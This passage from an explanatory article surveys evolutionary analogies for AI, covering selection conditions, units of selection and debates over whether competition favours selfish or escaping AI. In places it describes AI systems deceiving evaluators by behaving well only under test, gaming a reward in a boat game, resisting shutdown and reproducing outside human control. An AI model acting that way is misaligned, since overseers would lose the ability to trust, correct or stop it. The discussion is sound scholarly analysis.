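# Evolutionary analogies for AI systems: replication, selection and competition for compute and attention

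## What evolution requires and what could evolve in AI

Evolutionary analogies for artificial intelligence (AI) treat AI models as members of a population. Developers and users copy some models widely, alter others to make new versions and stop using the rest, so later models descend mostly from the ones that spread. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how closely this resembles evolution in nature and what kind of AI system it would favour. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know what natural selection requires and which things in AI could meet those requirements.

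### The conditions for natural selection

*The Units of Selection*, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), draws three principles from Darwin's theory. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls them perhaps the most commonly cited list of conditions. First, the members of a population differ (variation). Second, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, meaning they differ in fitness, the expected number of viable offspring. Third, offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While these conditions hold, variants that leave more descendants become a larger share of the population, and that change is selection. A population can also change without selection, for instance by luck when numbers are small, and biologists call this drift.

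Lewontin illustrated the principles with an experiment by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The experimenters put a single RNA molecule into a solution of RNA's building blocks, together with an enzyme that copies it. The enzyme occasionally makes mistakes, producing mutant molecules, and some are copied faster than the original. When the solution contained a substance that hinders copying, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Over an hour, if the ingredients lasted, the original would multiply about 25,000-fold and the mutant about a billion-fold. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on its environment as well as its own make-up.

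Lewontin's principles do not require an organism, and there is none in that test tube. For inheritance, they require only a correlation between parent and offspring, whether genes, culture or another mechanism produces it. They do not require scarcity either. When two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still become a larger share of the population.

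Many things meet conditions this general. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) contains a table that applies them to AI agents, car designs, languages and legal systems. Lewontin complained that biologists had plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism and almost no direct evidence for it. The same caution applies to AI, because a population of models may satisfy all three conditions while most of the change in it comes from something other than selection. The conditions also don't specify what does the selecting, so they cover both breeding, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and open selection, in which the environment selects and no one controls reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw this distinction under other names in *Evolvable AI*.

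The biologist Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). For selection to work on a replicator, its nature must also affect how many copies there are, as the sequence of Spiegelman's RNA did. Dawkins held that successful replicators have three properties: longevity, fecundity and copy fidelity, the last being the fraction of offspring that are exact copies of their parent. A replicator doesn't have to copy itself without help. Genes depend on machinery in the cell, as a page of text depends on a photocopier, so the theory could apply to AI models even if no model ever copied itself.

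Dawkins distinguished replicators from the bodies that carry them, which he called vehicles. The philosopher David Hull preferred the term interactor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as an entity that interacts as a whole with its environment, causing some replicators to multiply more than others. Some accounts of evolution require only reproduction, not replicators.

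### Machines and ideas as evolving things

Writers applied Darwin's theory to technology almost at once. In 1860, a year after *On the Origin of Species*, the botanist Asa Gray compared natural selection to the improvement of boats. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a historical study, suggests that this may be the first comparison of its kind. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, went much further in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in The Press of Christchurch on 13 June 1863. Butler traced the pocket watch to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and proposed that "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. He expected machines to become the superior race and to treat people kindly, since they would depend on people for feeding, repair and reproduction. He wrote that machines would continue to need people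 to reproduce, but a few lines later he said they might eventually develop reproductive organs, because people had an interest in giving them some. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed.

Butler had no idea how a machine could reproduce. The mathematician John von Neumann described a way in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. His design has a unit that builds any machine from a description, a unit that copies descriptions, and a controller that runs the builder, then the copier, and puts the copied description into the new machine. Given a description of itself, the whole assembly reproduces. The builder follows the description as instructions, while the copier duplicates it as text. *From Idea to Reality*, a companion study to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, identifies this dual use as the step that avoids an endless regress of descriptions within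 descriptions. Von Neumann likened the description to a gene. Most random changes to it would be fatal, but a change in a part that describes some by-product would pass harmlessly to the offspring. He added that the likeness is imperfect, since a real gene probably holds general cues rather than a complete blueprint. Dawkins (1976), in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, extended replication to culture. Tunes, catch-phrases and ideas, which he named memes, pass from brain to brain by imitation, and he counted them as a new kind of replicator whose evolution need not benefit the genes that built the brains.

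### What the unit would be in AI

For AI there are at least five candidates.

| Candidate | What passes to the copy | What varies | What counts as death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | The numbers that determine how a model behaves | The values, after further training or merging | Loss of the last copy |
| Family of models | Training recipe, data, sometimes weights | Size, data and methods from version to version | No one builds a successor |
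| An agent's code and prompt | Text | Wording, tools, choice of model | No one runs or adapts it |
| Design idea | A description in papers, code and people's heads | Details of each implementation | No working system uses it |
| Company | Routines, staff and know-how | Products, funding, release policy | Closure or takeover |

A weights file is the closest thing in AI to a gene. Computers copy it almost perfectly, so a variant appears only when someone makes one, usually by fine-tuning (training an existing model further). In Spiegelman's experiment, variants came from copying mistakes. This difference does not exclude weights from Lewontin's scheme, because he did not specify where variation must come from. The file is normally copied whole, like the genome of an asexual organism, and Dawkins was willing to treat such a genome as a single replicator.

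It is harder to say what counts as death for an AI model. Butler had already noticed this problem with machines when he asked, "what machine dies entirely in every part at one and the same instant?" A company that retires a model stops running it but may keep the file for years and run it again later, so a retired model is more dormant than dead. Anyone can download, copy and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so no one can be sure that every copy has been deleted.

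Heredity is looser in a family of models. A successor trained from scratch shares no weights with its predecessor, but the two still resemble each other if the same team used similar data and methods, or trained the newer model on the older one's outputs (a technique called distillation). In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) build a mathematical model of lineages, or chains of ancestors and descendants. A lineage in their model is something like a model family or a training recipe, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year. An individual is a fixed quantity of compute (the chips, memory and electricity used to train and run a model), just large enough to run one copy of a reference model. A large model therefore counts as several individuals, and a lineage reproduces whenever more hardware runs it.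 This makes a population easy to measure, but it treats growth and reproduction as the same thing.

Agents are models that carry out tasks in steps, using tools such as a web browser. Much of the difference between agents lies in the program code around the model and in the prompt, the written instructions it receives. Both people and agents can copy and edit this text in seconds. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which agents modify their own code, evaluate the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. Like a virus outside a cell, an agent's text does nothing without a model to run it.

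Design ideas, such as the transformer, the network layout behind most current language models, are memes. Dawkins admitted he was "on shaky ground" about the copy fidelity of memes, since everyone who passes on an idea alters it a little, so he counted only the part that all versions share as the meme. The biologist George Williams had set a stricter test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under which hereditary information is an evolutionary gene if the selection on it is several times stronger than its rate of change. Design ideas would fail this test if engineers changed them faster than competition could select among them.

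Companies fit the conditions worst. A successful AI company mostly gets bigger and seldom has offspring, apart from the occasional firm started by former employees. So few companies train the strongest models that one lawsuit or funding round can alter the population as much as any inherited trait. Companies fit better as interactors, because they raise the money, buy the chips and decide which weights to copy.

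These units are nested, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles crowd out the normal ones within a cell, even though a fungus with only abnormal particles dies. Similarly, a prompt could spread among users because it gets a model to break its rules, and the developer could then withdraw the model. A claim that "AI is evolving" is hard to assess unless its author names the unit.

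Another equally common analogy compares the training of a single model with human evolution. In training, gradient descent adjusts the model's weights in small steps so that it makes fewer errors. On this view, natural selection shaped humans for reproduction, yet humans ended up with aims of their own and use contraception, so a model might likewise end up with aims that its developers did not intend. This argument does not require a population of models. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes a kind of selection inside a single network, in which weight patterns are the variation and gradient descent amplifies the useful ones, but it distinguishes this from evolution acting on variants of the complete system. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI systems do not naturally have any heritable variation,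 because many models are single, monolithic entities. That objection is fair for one model in training but weaker for a population in which people keep deriving new models from old ones. Training and selection among models could also favor different traits, for example if developers trained models to use few resources while customers kept choosing the ones that used more.

### Compute and attention

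Copying a weights file takes few resources, so the number of files is a poor measure of which models are competing successfully. Running a model takes compute, and a chip busy with one model cannot run another at the same time. The other scarce resource is attention, which here means the time, use and preference that people give to a model or its output, not the neural network component of the same name. Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence links the two, because the revenue and attention that running systems earn can finance more of them. Dawkins discussed both resources in 1976. He observed that computer centres charged for processing time and memory, and that a brain can do only one or a few things at once, so a meme that dominates someone's attention leaves less for its rivals.

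A small calculation shows how quickly a modest advantage adds up. Suppose that models A and B each have half of all use. In every round the use of A grows by a factor of 1.2, while the use of B stays level. If fitness is the factor by which a model's use grows in a round, then

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness,

where mean fitness is the average over both models, weighted by their shares. In the first round it is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1, and A's share becomes 0.5 × 1.2 ÷ 1.1, or 54.5%. Mean fitness then rises to about 1.109, because more of the use now belongs to the faster grower, and the second round takes A to 59.0%.

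| Rounds | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 13.9% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 2.5% |

After ten rounds, use of model A has grown by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.19, so its share is 6.19 ÷ (6.19 + 1), or 86%. Model B has lost no users in absolute terms, like the slower bacteria in Lewontin's broth. But B would be worse off if compute were fixed. If the two models had started with 100 chips each and no one could add more, the same shares would leave B with about 28.

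Real growth factors change over time. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao also add up the offspring of two competing lineages, but they let the environment change at random between generations, so behaviour that succeeds in one generation can fail in the next. The constant-growth calculation also assumes perfect heredity, meaning that every later copy or successor of A keeps whatever made A grow faster. The Price equation, a more general formula for change under selection, does not need this assumption. If A grew faster because of a price cut that its developer does not repeat for the next version, A gains share for a while without any evolution taking place.

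## The argument that competition selects for selfish AI

A model can gain users because it is cheap or accurate, but also because it flatters people or is awkward to switch off, and its share grows the same way in either case. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, builds on this point in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He expects competition among companies and armed forces to favour AI systems that spread at people's expense, even if no one sets out to build them. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that breeding can just as well produce docile systems. During a later dispute over *Evolvable AI*, Boudry argued again in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

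### The steps of the argument

Hendrycks's case has four steps.

1. AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, so they meet the conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition among companies and militaries weakens people's control over which systems spread.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

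Selection needs a population, and Hendrycks expects many AI systems to improve side by side, because customers need different things and several systems can work in parallel. He also expects them to resemble their predecessors, since developers reuse what worked before. His example from outside AI is the web browser. Microsoft used its monopoly to promote Internet Explorer, but users left because it was slow, insecure and unable to display many pages properly. Microsoft ended support for it in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, now runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Hendrycks says Chrome was so good at propagating its information that even its rival now imitates it.

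He illustrates the loss of control with a story that he labels speculative. A company has an AI system write advertisements from detailed instructions. After a year of good results, the managers stop checking its work and just ask for a new campaign. Later they give it access to a bank account. Rivals that refuse to do the same fall behind. Some companies also loosen the rules, replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", and their systems do better because the looser rule gives them more options. Governments at war could face even stronger pressure. If leaders expect certain defeat without autonomous weapons, they may accept a 10% chance of losing control of them.

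His evidence is historical. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and today's language models perform better and handle a wider range of tasks, but no one can inspect their workings in the same way. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, despite its developers' efforts to prevent such answers. So developers gave up transparency for performance, but they kept the kind of control that matters for selection, the power to decide which models to copy and release.

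Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an organism or system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the intention. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. The genes of the more violent lions spread as a result, whether or not the lions understand why. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a restatement of the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues, applies the word to traits that expand the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans.

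Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" broadly. An AI system counts as selfish if it automates a job and leaves the worker unemployed, if it helps people build more capable AI that is harder to understand, or if it begs its owner not to turn it off, since people may then protect it. Generous behavior can also count as selfish. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder saves relatives that carry the same genes, and Hendrycks likewise calls AI systems selfish if they help one another but not humans.

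To show how such traits could spread, Hendrycks compares a system that is easy to deactivate with one that a company relies on every day. People are much more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to remain in use. A careful developer cannot fix this alone, because someone else can build a less restrained system that outcompetes the careful developer's. Hendrycks considers it settled that selection will act on AI, but he leaves open how strong it will be. That depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how many variants there are and how intense the competition is.

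### Why cooperation might leave people out

Natural selection has also produced a lot of cooperation. Vampire bats feed hungry group members, and people often help strangers. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms that biologists use to explain such behaviour and argues that they would mostly lead AI systems to cooperate with each other.

One is reciprocity, in which an animal or person helps others because they may return the favour, or because a good reputation attracts help. This works only while both sides have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks far more capable AI systems would have as little reason to cooperate with people. The comparison assumes that AI no longer needs people. As long as customers pay for the chips and electricity, a model they abandon loses its compute.

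Kin selection explains why animals help their relatives. A gene for helping can spread if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper,

with benefit and cost both counted in offspring. The relatedness of full siblings is one half, so helping a sibling pays if it gains the sibling more than two offspring for each one it costs the helper. Hendrycks prints the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. People and AI systems share almost no inherited information, while two copies of the same weights share all of it. Kin selection would therefore favour AI systems that help their own copies.

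Groups whose members cooperate can also outcompete other groups. But once people contribute nothing, groups made up only of AI systems would do better than groups that include people. Cooperation within a group is also often accompanied by hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack other troops.

Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent systems will be more moral. This would protect people only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and AI systems acted on them. He doubts that anyone should count on all three conditions. For instance, a powerful system aiming to maximise the total pleasure in the world might decide that digital minds would use space and energy more efficiently than people do.

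He proposes three kinds of remedy. The first is better training objectives, the measures that developers reward during training. Objectives are hard to get right. In a boat-racing game, an AI system scored more by circling past the same three targets than by finishing the race, even though it crashed into other boats and caught fire. Hendrycks suggests an objective that represents several moral views at once. If people gave utilitarianism a 40% chance of being correct, and Kantian ethics and virtue ethics 30% each, the system would simulate a parliament with delegates in those proportions, let them bargain and follow the result.

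The second remedy works inside the system, because a system could still behave well during training and differently afterwards. Developers could add a separate module, called an artificial conscience, to block immoral actions, and they could use other neural networks to inspect the system for signs of deception. The third remedy relies on institutions. Governments could regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and AI systems could form a coalition, with human help, to restrain any member that tries to dominate. Hendrycks points out that such a coalition would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and that it could turn against people.

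He also advises against giving AI systems rights for several decades, since rights would limit people's ability to influence which systems persist. He urges countries and companies to cooperate to end the competition that drives selection. Much of this programme would return control over AI reproduction to people, though Boudry and Friederich think people still have that control.

### Darwinian spaces

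Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Their objection is that the conditions are a bare minimum, which very different processes can satisfy. To compare these processes they use a framework that Godfrey-Smith set out in his 2009 book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree and places each population in an abstract space. Five of its dimensions are:

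- **Fidelity of heredity:** how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- **Abundance of variation:** how much the members of the population differ.
- **Competition to reproduce:** how far one member's success reduces the success of others.
- **Smoothness of the fitness landscape:** whether small changes in traits bring only small changes in fitness.
- **Dependence on intrinsic traits:** how far reproductive success reflects a member's own features and not its luck or location.

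Another dimension is reproductive specialisation, such as the division between the cells that form eggs and sperm and the rest of the body. Paradigm cases of natural selection have plentiful variation, a fairly smooth fitness landscape, and copying that is accurate but not perfect. Marginal cases lack some of these features, as with most computer viruses, which copy themselves but do not mutate, and successful empires, which grow without having offspring. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that reproductive competition is a core feature of the paradigm cases.

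*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a plain-language version of the argument, adds a second space that separates evolution from deliberate design. Its dimensions are whether variation is random or directed, whether selection is blind or guided, and whether design is bottom-up or top-down. The table gives approximate positions for wolves, dogs and commercial AI models in both spaces.

| Dimension | Wolves | Dogs | Commercial AI models |
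|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | High | High | Almost perfect for copied weights, looser between generations |
| Abundance of variation | Many genetic differences | Many genetic differences | Many fine-tuned variants of a few base models |
| Competition to reproduce | For mates, food and territory | For selection by breeders | For customers and compute |
| Smoothness of the landscape | Fairly smooth | Fairly smooth | Uncertain |
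| Dependence on intrinsic traits | High | High, where breeders choose by traits | Mixed, since price and marketing also matter |
| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | The same, but breeders choose the pairs | Mostly deliberate changes by developers |
| Selection | Blind | Guided by breeders | Guided by developers, buyers and regulators |
| Design | Bottom-up | Mostly bottom-up | Planned training, but internal workings that no one designed |

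Boudry and Friederich argue that AI falls short of the paradigm in several ways. AI companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so separate lineages merge again. Bacteria also exchange genes across lineages, but most animals inherit only from their parents. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes. Boudry and Friederich consider guided selection the most important difference, because the people who select decide which traits succeed even when variation is random. For example, mutation supplies new variants in both wolves and dogs, yet breeders have produced dogs that are far tamer than wolves.

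### Docile dogs and safer aircraft

The main objection to Hendrycks is that he changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's definition, which includes breeding, to argue that selection will act on AI, but his examples of selection producing selfishness are lions, cuckoos and parasites, which people did not breed. Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, and that many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing.

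Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, whatever its temperament. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, since most of them choose their own mates. AI models meet it, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. They note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. But breeding doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred some dogs to fight, and a military could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

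Their argument about docility depends on the foresight of developers and buyers. A developer who expects customers to reject a dangerous chatbot has a reason to correct it before release, and a buyer can refuse one that disobeys. Boudry observes that companies hurry to fix models that encourage suicide or tell users to leave their spouses. Some models have become so cautious that customers find them boring. He extends the point to rival countries, arguing that a government may want killer robots but has no use for ones that turn on their makers.

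Competition might still push developers to cut corners on safety. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies competed. Airlines depend on passengers who fear crashes, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

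Both examples depend heavily on regulation. Hendrycks also cites aviation, but he credits the US Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve new aircraft, and reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years. He adds that governments wrote many of those rules only after fatal accidents. Boudry and Friederich themselves make their argument conditional on strict standards, liability laws and buyers who want safety. Airline passengers also bear the risk of a crash, whereas a company may profit from an AI system that harms workers or competitors. In that case, even a well-informed buyer has little reason to reject the system.

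Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences. The first is that AI has so many uses that regulators may fail to foresee how it will go wrong. They respond that many uses also mean many rounds of testing, each of which gives people another chance to select against bad behaviour. The second is that AI systems are opaque, even to their developers. They compare developers with early breeders, who knew nothing about genes and sometimes got unpleasant surprises, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous. Those breeders still chose the traits they wanted, which shows that people can guide selection without understanding the mechanism. However, a harmful trait can stay hidden until people eat the crop.

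Like the argument's proponents, Boudry and Friederich would expect some AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems competed for survival, resources and reproduction over many generations with no one in charge. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a military park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry supported a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

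Boudry and Friederich think, however, that highly intelligent systems might plan their own successors after escaping human control. This process would be neither breeding nor blind selection, though it could still go badly for people.

### What selection acts on in machine learning

Eric Drexler (2025) reaches a similar view of breeding in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* by looking at how developers make AI systems. He begins with the fact that an animal has to stay alive to reproduce, and that every part of it evolved under that condition. Machine learning has no equivalent step in which whole systems struggle to survive. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights, and researchers keep the architectures that learn efficiently and the training procedures and datasets that yield useful systems. None of this directly rewards a system for continuing to exist.

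In training, even a poor intermediate state provides information for the next adjustment, whereas an animal that dies without offspring passes nothing on. It may also be unclear what would count as the survivor, because a single AI product can consist of dozens of models that start up for one task and stop when it is finished.

Drexler compares the result with domestic animals, which people selected for usefulness and good temper. Still, his main worry is that selection will make AI very good at pleasing people in ways that damage their judgement and independence, as social media products did when companies optimised them for engagement. Models can also imitate the self-preserving people in their training data. In a note, he concedes that some kinds of training, or economic pressure on AI and the companies behind it, could produce self-preserving behaviour under particular conditions.

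*Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a contrary view, describing evolution as a physical process that extends beyond the code computed inside a machine. This is relevant to Hendrycks's argument, which is mainly about which finished systems people keep, copy and imitate. If a company cannot easily replace an AI system, the system stays in use even though no training objective ever rewarded it for lasting. Drexler gives a good reason to doubt that ordinary training produces an animal-like drive to survive, but selection after release could still favour products that are hard to abandon.

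### Which premise carries the weight

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for selection and that blind selection could produce dangerous systems. The argument therefore rests mostly on the claim that competition weakens human control. Hendrycks defends this claim in an appendix explaining why he doesn't separate artificial from natural selection. A manager who must keep up with rivals picks whatever AI system is most competitive, so in his view the market does the selecting and the manager merely carries it out. Competition does limit people's choices in this way, but it pushes them towards deceptive systems only if deception helps a company win, which depends on what its customers reward and what regulators punish.

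Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects, so an obedient, inexpensive system that puts many people out of work counts as selfish even if it never resists an instruction. He acknowledges that selfishness in this sense does not entail seeking power or preserving oneself, since sharing resources or dying for relatives can sometimes spread more copies. He therefore needs separate evidence that the winning systems will deceive people and seek power. Boudry and Friederich argue in reply against the emergence of domineering AI, but docile systems could still displace workers on a large scale.

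Whether competition selects for selfish AI depends largely on whether buyers can see the traits they are selecting. A breeder can usually tell whether a dog bites, but the buyer of an AI system sees its price, speed and answers, and may be unable to check whether the answers are true. Hendrycks warns that when human judges reward what they believe to be correct, training can favour a model that tells them what they expect to hear. Tests may not reveal the problem either, because an AI system that recognised a test could behave well only while it was being tested. Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests.

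Boudry and Friederich answer that a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, which makes the argument circular. This is a fair reply if selfishness means having selfish goals, but it is less persuasive if selfishness is defined by effects, because deception can evolve without any intention to deceive. The killdeer, an American bird, leads predators away from its nest by acting injured, and birds that did this well left more young. Similarly, a model might happen to behave better in tests than in use, and developers would then be more likely to release it. Boudry and Friederich are more convincing when they object that they know of no compelling reason to expect such a trait to build up over many generations of models without developers noticing it and selecting against it.

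Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?* and writes that a deployed language model's propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. That seems too strong, since a model that misleads customers about its quality may keep them longer.

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion without a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many. Cowen wanted a model that included two features. One is that people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least at first. The other is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to results when the person who hires it cannot fully observe its work. Cowen suggested that such contracts might get the best possible result from AI systems that were indifferent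 to risk, while systems that disliked risk would do less than they should but often still a fair amount.

Cowen was also unimpressed by Hendrycks's anecdotes about bad incentives. In one, a dog in Paris was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children into the river. Cowen asked how often that sort of thing happens.

Even a very simple model shows what the verbal arguments leave out. Suppose that a harmful trait makes the use of an AI system grow 1.2 times as fast as that of its rivals. In every round, people notice the trait in a fraction *q* of the systems that have it and stop using them. The fitness of these systems relative to their rivals is then

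1.2 × (1 − *q*).

The trait spreads if its relative fitness is greater than 1, which requires *q* to be below about 17%. If people catch 10% of the systems in each round, relative fitness is 1.08, and a trait that starts with 1% of all use reaches about 32% after fifty rounds. If they catch 25%, relative fitness is 0.90, and the trait falls from 1% to about 0.35% after ten rounds.

Neither Hendrycks nor Boudry and Friederich estimate the growth advantage or the rate of detection, so we can't tell from their arguments which side of the threshold real markets are on. Researchers have since built fuller models, including one by Harris that deals with deception. The growth advantage and the detection rate probably also differ between markets. A willingness to bend the rules might win customers for advertising software but lose them for medical software, where mistakes are easier to trace and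 lawsuits more likely.

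## Human breeding or open selection: the dispute of 2026

Boudry and Friederich's case for docile AI depends on people controlling which systems reproduce. In April 2026 the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that people could soon lose this control. Boudry answered in essays and in a letter to the journal, and the three replied in July. Both sides accept Lewontin's conditions and distinguish breeding from open selection. They disagree about how close AI is to reproducing outside human control, and whether breeding is safe in the meantime.

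### Evolvable AI

Müller and colleagues define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. The definition covers prompts, add-on modules and training methods as well as weights. The researchers expect current trends to produce such systems soon.

Breeding, which Müller and colleagues call the breeder scenario, is already common in AI research. One of their examples, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, is AutoML-Zero, a project in which short programs built from basic mathematical operations evolved until they rediscovered core ideas of machine learning. In open selection, their ecosystem scenario, variants spread because they are good at persisting, taking resources or getting round restrictions. Müller and colleagues argue that this reliably produces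 cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Their evidence includes Tierra, a digital world in which self-copying programs evolved into parasites.

A bred population would move to open selection if its members could copy themselves without anyone's approval, pass on their changes, and survive or disappear according to how well they spread. Müller and colleagues see movement in this direction in agents that improve their own learning rules, reward themselves or deploy themselves. The Brighter Side of News reports that AI has not crossed two thresholds, self-maintenance and open-ended evolution, because people still maintain AI systems and deployment policies limit how they evolve. The policies look like the weaker barrier, since a company can change them at any time.

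In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry disputes one of the examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine. He counts it as breeding because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which of its agents have offspring.

Müller and colleagues expect that open selection, if it began, would be much faster than biological evolution. Animals mostly have to wait for useful mutations, and what they learn in life does not enter their genes. An AI system could write what it has learned into the version its successors inherit. It could also borrow code from unrelated systems, as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other bacteria. A language model could work out which code would help it spread and look for it online.

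They also argue that the danger does not depend on human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no mind, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Microbes called cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen through photosynthesis, which made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI and people use the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert some that people need to survive. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 article on evolving physical robots, had similarly argued that robots with the intelligence of animals could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated in large numbers as ants and wasps do.

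These examples show that harm does not require intelligence. They are less informative about how soon a simple AI system could do comparable harm, because rabies and cyanobacteria evolved in the wild over a very long time.

### A new major transition?

The paper's subtitle warns of "a new major transition in evolution". The phrase comes from a 1995 book by Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith about the few times evolution changed how living things store and pass on information. In many of these transitions, things that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger whole. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* gives the example of the eukaryotic cell, the kind that makes up animals and plants. It most likely arose when a bacterium began to live inside another microbe, an archaeon. The ancestors of both could live and reproduce on their own, but afterwards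 the two reproduced only together, as one cell.

Müller and colleagues see early signs of a major transition in AI. Systems are becoming more complex, developers pass on traits by merging models and adding modules, and teams of agents are starting to work as units. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks replies that similar changes occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they do not yet show that a major transition is under way.

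A stricter test, suggested by the eukaryotic cell, is whether the members of a group can no longer reproduce outside it. Teams of AI agents currently fail this test, because anyone who holds one member's weights can copy that member alone. Critics of the 1995 list applied the test to its last entry, the rise of human societies with language, and concluded that this entry did not qualify. Szathmáry has also warned that AI might "replace or at least dominate humans". That would be a catastrophe, but one population replacing another is not a transition in this stricter sense.

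### Many breeders or an ecology

Since anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, its developer can't decide which variants survive. Müller and colleagues say that Boudry and Friederich overlooked this and assumed central control. They write that the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology" because so many users, hobbyists and competitors do the selecting.

Boudry answers that having many breeders is the historical norm. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds through separate decisions, many of them unconscious. They wanted different things, so dogs evolved in many directions. Boudry thinks the same variety of aims makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

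Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then favour whatever holds people's attention or gets past its filters, and criminals may favour skill at attacking computers. Boudry accepts this but still calls it breeding. He compares it to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and blames the harm on the companies' pursuit of profit, not on blind evolution. The two sides also disagree about sugar beet. Müller and colleagues ask who controlled whom when people bred it to be sweeter, which Boudry likens to saying that poodle genes manipulate people into finding poodles cute.

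Boudry is right about the individual user, who can delete a variant and end its line of copies on that machine. But no one can do this for the whole population, and a developer who finds a dangerous flaw cannot recall the copies. His argument from variety also holds only while the selectors want different things. Dog owners wanted different things, but people who use AI for very different purposes may all prefer a cheap, agreeable model. Their separate choices would then push the whole population in a direction that none of them had chosen. The July reply does not return to this question.

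### Selecting for intelligence

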